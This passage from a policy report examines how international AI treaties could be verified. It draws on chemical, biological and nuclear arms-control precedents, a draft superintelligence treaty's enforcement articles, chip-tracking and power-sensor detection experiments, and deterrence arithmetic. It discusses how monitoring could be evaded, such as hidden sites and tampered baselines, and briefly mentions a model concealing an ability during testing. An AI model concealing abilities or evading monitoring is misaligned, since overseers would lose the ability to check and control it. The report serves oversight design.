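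The speed of AI development matters less for some red lines than for others. A rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons does not become outdated when models improve, and neither does a ban on generating child sexual abuse material. Governments could put these prohibitions into ordinary treaties now. A limit on training computation or on a model's success rate in a replication test needs a procedure for updating it, like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments.

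Adjustments require governments to accept in advance that others may tighten their obligations. Even the United States can accept this, as the Senate showed when it approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. However, in 2006 an American appeals court ruled that certain later decisions by the protocol's parties were political commitments that US courts could not enforce. Those decisions concerned exemptions for a pesticide and were not formal adjustments. Still, drafters of an AI treaty would need to specify which changes are legally binding, and Congress would need to give an American regulator the power to apply them.

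## Verification and compliance

Even if a treaty is binding and its limits can be updated, each government will want to know whether its rivals are complying. Inspectors could start counting AI chips almost immediately, but they may never be able to confirm that military software leaves firing decisions to a human.

### What inspectors would have to check

A limit on development is the easiest kind of red line to check, because large training runs need a building with thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the developer use its chips as it declared? Did the rules allow that use? Did the same data centre also do undeclared work? Does the state have other, hidden data centres?

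To check a limit on capabilities, a regulator can run tests such as the replication trials described earlier. But it also has to know that the company is using the model it submitted and has no stronger one in reserve, so the regulator needs some of the same access to data centres. To check limits on behaviour, it needs tests before release and incident reports afterwards.

Limits on use depend mostly on audits, records and complaints. Auditors could find out fairly easily whether a welfare office scores citizens with AI, but an intelligence agency is much harder to audit. The United States' bulk collection of phone records became public in 2013 because a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked the evidence. Weapons pose a similar problem. Two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that requires a person to approve each strike, and soldiers could change the setting after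 the inspectors leave.

| Kind of line | Checkable today | Needs new tools | May never be fully checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Large, known data centres with inspectors inside | Telling training from other work without constant access | Small experiments and well-hidden sites |
| Capability | Models that developers submit for testing | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Whether a model concealed an ability |
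| Behaviour | Incidents that companies disclose | Activity records that developers cannot alter | Conduct in situations nobody tested |
| Use | Companies and civilian public services | Military records that prove compliance without exposing secrets | Secret use by armed forces and intelligence agencies |

Models with published weights are a problem for every kind of red line except those on development. Anyone can copy the weights, and no inspector could find all the copies.

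### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

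Inspections might not have exposed everything, because a factory can use the same equipment to make vaccines and anthrax. But they would have made it much harder for the Soviet Union to keep blaming tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. States later spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

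### An inspectorate that finds what states declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors verified the destruction of every stockpile that parties declared, about 72,000 tonnes in total. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023. Inspectors also visit private chemical plants.

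The OPCW has been much less effective with weapons that states hid. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it had not declared everything. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Russia vetoed the renewal of a separate UN–OPCW inquiry that was identifying those responsible, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

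Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, men Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury.

Under the convention, any party with such suspicions can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No party has ever done so, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Governments may fear a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

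The contrast between the two conventions makes inspections look somewhat more effective than they are, because chemical arsenals are bulky and most states that declared them wanted to get rid of them anyway.

### What nuclear safeguards show

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals as a precedent for monitoring data centres. The IAEA's work shows that states will accept permanent monitoring of a valuable civilian industry.

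Cameras at declared sites did not reveal Iraq's secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for undeclared material in states that agreed to them. In North Korea, its inspectors noticed in 1992 that the declared plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the international response failed to stop it from eventually building nuclear weapons.

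Nuclear material is also easier to track than AI. Inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium on a wall years after a plant has closed. Chips are physical and scarce, like nuclear equipment, but the weights of a trained model are digital files and, unlike plutonium, can be copied.

Nuclear safeguards apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited, voluntary inspections, whereas inspectors under an AI treaty would have to start with the United States and China. American and Soviet arms control is a closer precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side could keep inspectors at the gates of a missile factory on the other's territory for 13 years. The inspectors could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the factory. Inspectors of AI data centres would probably need to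 go inside.

### The enforcement articles of the superintelligence treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to cover both declared and hidden activity. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. A developer with 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the amount of training that requires approval and two years to reach the amount that the treaty bans.

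- **Chips (Articles V and VI):** parties register their clusters within 120 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Monitors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they cannot monitor has to stop making them.
- **Use (Article VII):** inspectors, cameras and sensors monitor what the chips are doing. If the monitors cannot tell, the operator must switch the chips off.
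- **Research (Articles VIII and IX):** parties restrict research that would make training much more efficient or help developers avoid monitoring. Checks could include interviews with researchers and auditors inside high-risk organisations.
- **Hidden activity (Article X):** parties offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of an approved request, up to 20 times a year.
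- **Response (Articles XI and XII):** an accused party has five days to explain itself. The penalties start with measures such as sanctions and can end with sabotage or military strikes on data centres.
- **Withdrawal (Article XV):** a party can leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time it must give up or disable its large clusters.

The United States and China could each use its veto on the draft AI treaty's executive council to block an inspection of its own sites, which is a serious weakness. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The AI draft partly compensates for this weakness by relying on the two countries' own intelligence agencies.

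Article XII would probably be the hardest to accept. It would allow strikes even on countries that never joined, and it justifies them as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many international lawyers would dispute this justification, because the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one.

### What today's tools can find

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Such sites have large cooling plants that look odd on a small building. The cooling equipment at a site a tenth of that size could belong to a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

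These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

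Better algorithms make dangerous training runs harder to find every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three annually. If a dangerous training run needed 100,000 H100s today, it would need about 10,000 in two years and about 1,000 in four. Monitoring smaller sites would also be expensive, because the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

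Restricting research could slow this trend, but research is even harder to monitor. Scher lists 28 possible ways to monitor it, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI systems that review code, and sting operations. He also cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new algorithms used in two leading models. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. A ban could still have a large effect, since most researchers and companies obey the law. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

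Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they have more options. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a small, loyal group.

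The technical layers of verification are mostly unfinished. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters inside chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both sides could trust to record a data centre's network traffic for later checking, but the design is still schematic. Until such technology is ready, physical inspections can often substitute for it, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

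Some experiments are encouraging. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded its normal, permitted work. A program trained only on those recordings then checked for activity that differed from them. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson mixed short bursts of training into permitted work, the program caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

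The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate with confidence, but if each of 10,000 chips produced false alarms that often, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. They would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating. Kimpson also found that the method can fail, sometimes without warning, if the original recordings are incomplete or the operator has tampered with them. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely. The experiment did not include an operator who studied the detector and adapted to it.

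### How much detection is enough

Verification can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected, loses 20 if others detect it, and gets 0 if it complies. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 10(1 − *d*) − 20*d* on average, or 10 − 30*d*. Cheating is therefore worse than complying once *d* exceeds one third.

A single check that catches 30% of violations does not quite deter cheating, which still has an expected gain of 1. Adding a second, independent check of the same quality raises the chance of detection to 51% and turns that expected gain into a loss of 5.3. Five such checks all miss a violation with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so together they catch about 83%.

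The required chance of detection is *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from undetected cheating and *L* is the loss from detection. If a government valued secret AI development at 100 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 83.3%, and five checks would fall just short.

The 83% figure also assumes that a cheating state has to get past all five checks. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat would choose the route with the weakest monitoring. If all five checks cover declared data centres and only one 30% check looks for hidden ones, the state will build a hidden one and face a 30% chance of detection. The five checks might also fail together, for example if they all depend on the same corrupt official.

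More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the five checks wrongly flags an innocent state 5% of the time, at least one will do so about 23% of the time. Parties need a quick way to resolve false alarms, or they may start to ignore real ones.

A state caught cheating loses the 20 only if other states punish it. With five checks, they would have to punish more than 40% of the violations they detected for a state to expect a net loss from cheating, assuming that it keeps its gain if it goes unpunished. Syria's record suggests that governments cannot assume this will happen.

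### Detection has to come early

Suppose a secret project needs six months to build a dangerous system. If inspectors take four months to find it and governments take another three to agree on a response, they act a month too late. By then the violator may be too powerful to punish. The IAEA plans for a similar problem. It aims to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, but allows a year for material that would need much more processing.

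The time available to detect a violation of an AI agreement may shrink while the agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that both agree to pause AI development. Both keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development could move faster than before. In the model, a follower that resumed at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but only 5.74 months if it resumed two years later.

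A shorter warning time requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months because the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile for 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start.

These dates are only illustrations, because they assume invented payoffs and computing power that doubles every six months. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason to limit the supply of chips as well as their use. The draft superintelligence treaty would let its executive council cap annual chip production for this purpose.

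### Secrecy, sovereignty and private ownership

An inspector who can see what a data centre is doing might also be able to steal a model or learn military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare largely because the openness needed to reassure a rival can make a country less secure. Gan's model does not include this risk, so real agreements might be harder to sustain than the model implies.

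Engineers hope to let inspectors check a model without seeing it. Under one design, both sides would secure a small group of computers, load the model and the tests onto it, and release only a pass or fail result. Some AI chips already have security features meant for this kind of work, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried them in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect attackers could defeat current versions. The draft treaty would give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive military sites, but a government that wanted to cheat might do so there.

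Sovereignty may be a bigger obstacle than technology. The United States has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. An administration that rejects "globalist" regulation is unlikely to give inspectors more access to the country's leading AI laboratories. Finke argues that governments accepted unprecedented nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. If so, governments will not accept AI inspections until their leaders are similarly worried. Negotiators could make inspections easier to accept by covering only the largest sites, limiting the number of visits and letting the two powers inspect each other directly, as Washington and Moscow did.

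Private ownership need not prevent close inspection. Most American nuclear power stations are privately owned, yet government inspectors work at them full-time. The draft treaty would let companies keep their chips and use them for permitted work, although owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely. Governments might owe compensation if the rules made a company's property worthless.

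Some of the methods Scher lists for monitoring individual researchers, such as lie detectors and software that tracks employees, would be intrusive even if they worked. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. A government could also use a list of AI researchers to control its critics. Restricting checks to large data centres would protect more people but leave small-scale research largely unmonitored.

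### Endorsing a line before anyone can check it

States have often endorsed limits that nobody could verify, usually when they expected to lose little if others cheated. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and considered biological ones unreliable. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons also has no verification, but each side has its own reasons to abide by it.

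Governments are more careful about agreeing to limits they cannot verify when cheating could bring a strategic advantage. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect. Governments would probably be similarly careful about a cap on frontier AI training, at least while American and Chinese leaders believe that the most advanced AI will decide which country is stronger.

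States can start negotiating before verification technology is finished, and they can start building it before they have a treaty. In 1976 an international group of scientists began working out how to detect underground nuclear tests, 20 years before governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The monitoring network that grew out of this work detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, even though the treaty is still not in force.

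Governments could begin similar trials for AI at data centres whose owners volunteer. On Ansari's timetable, if chip companies started work on built-in meters in January 2027, the meters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. A training limit adopted before then would have to rely mainly on inspectors, external sensors and informants.
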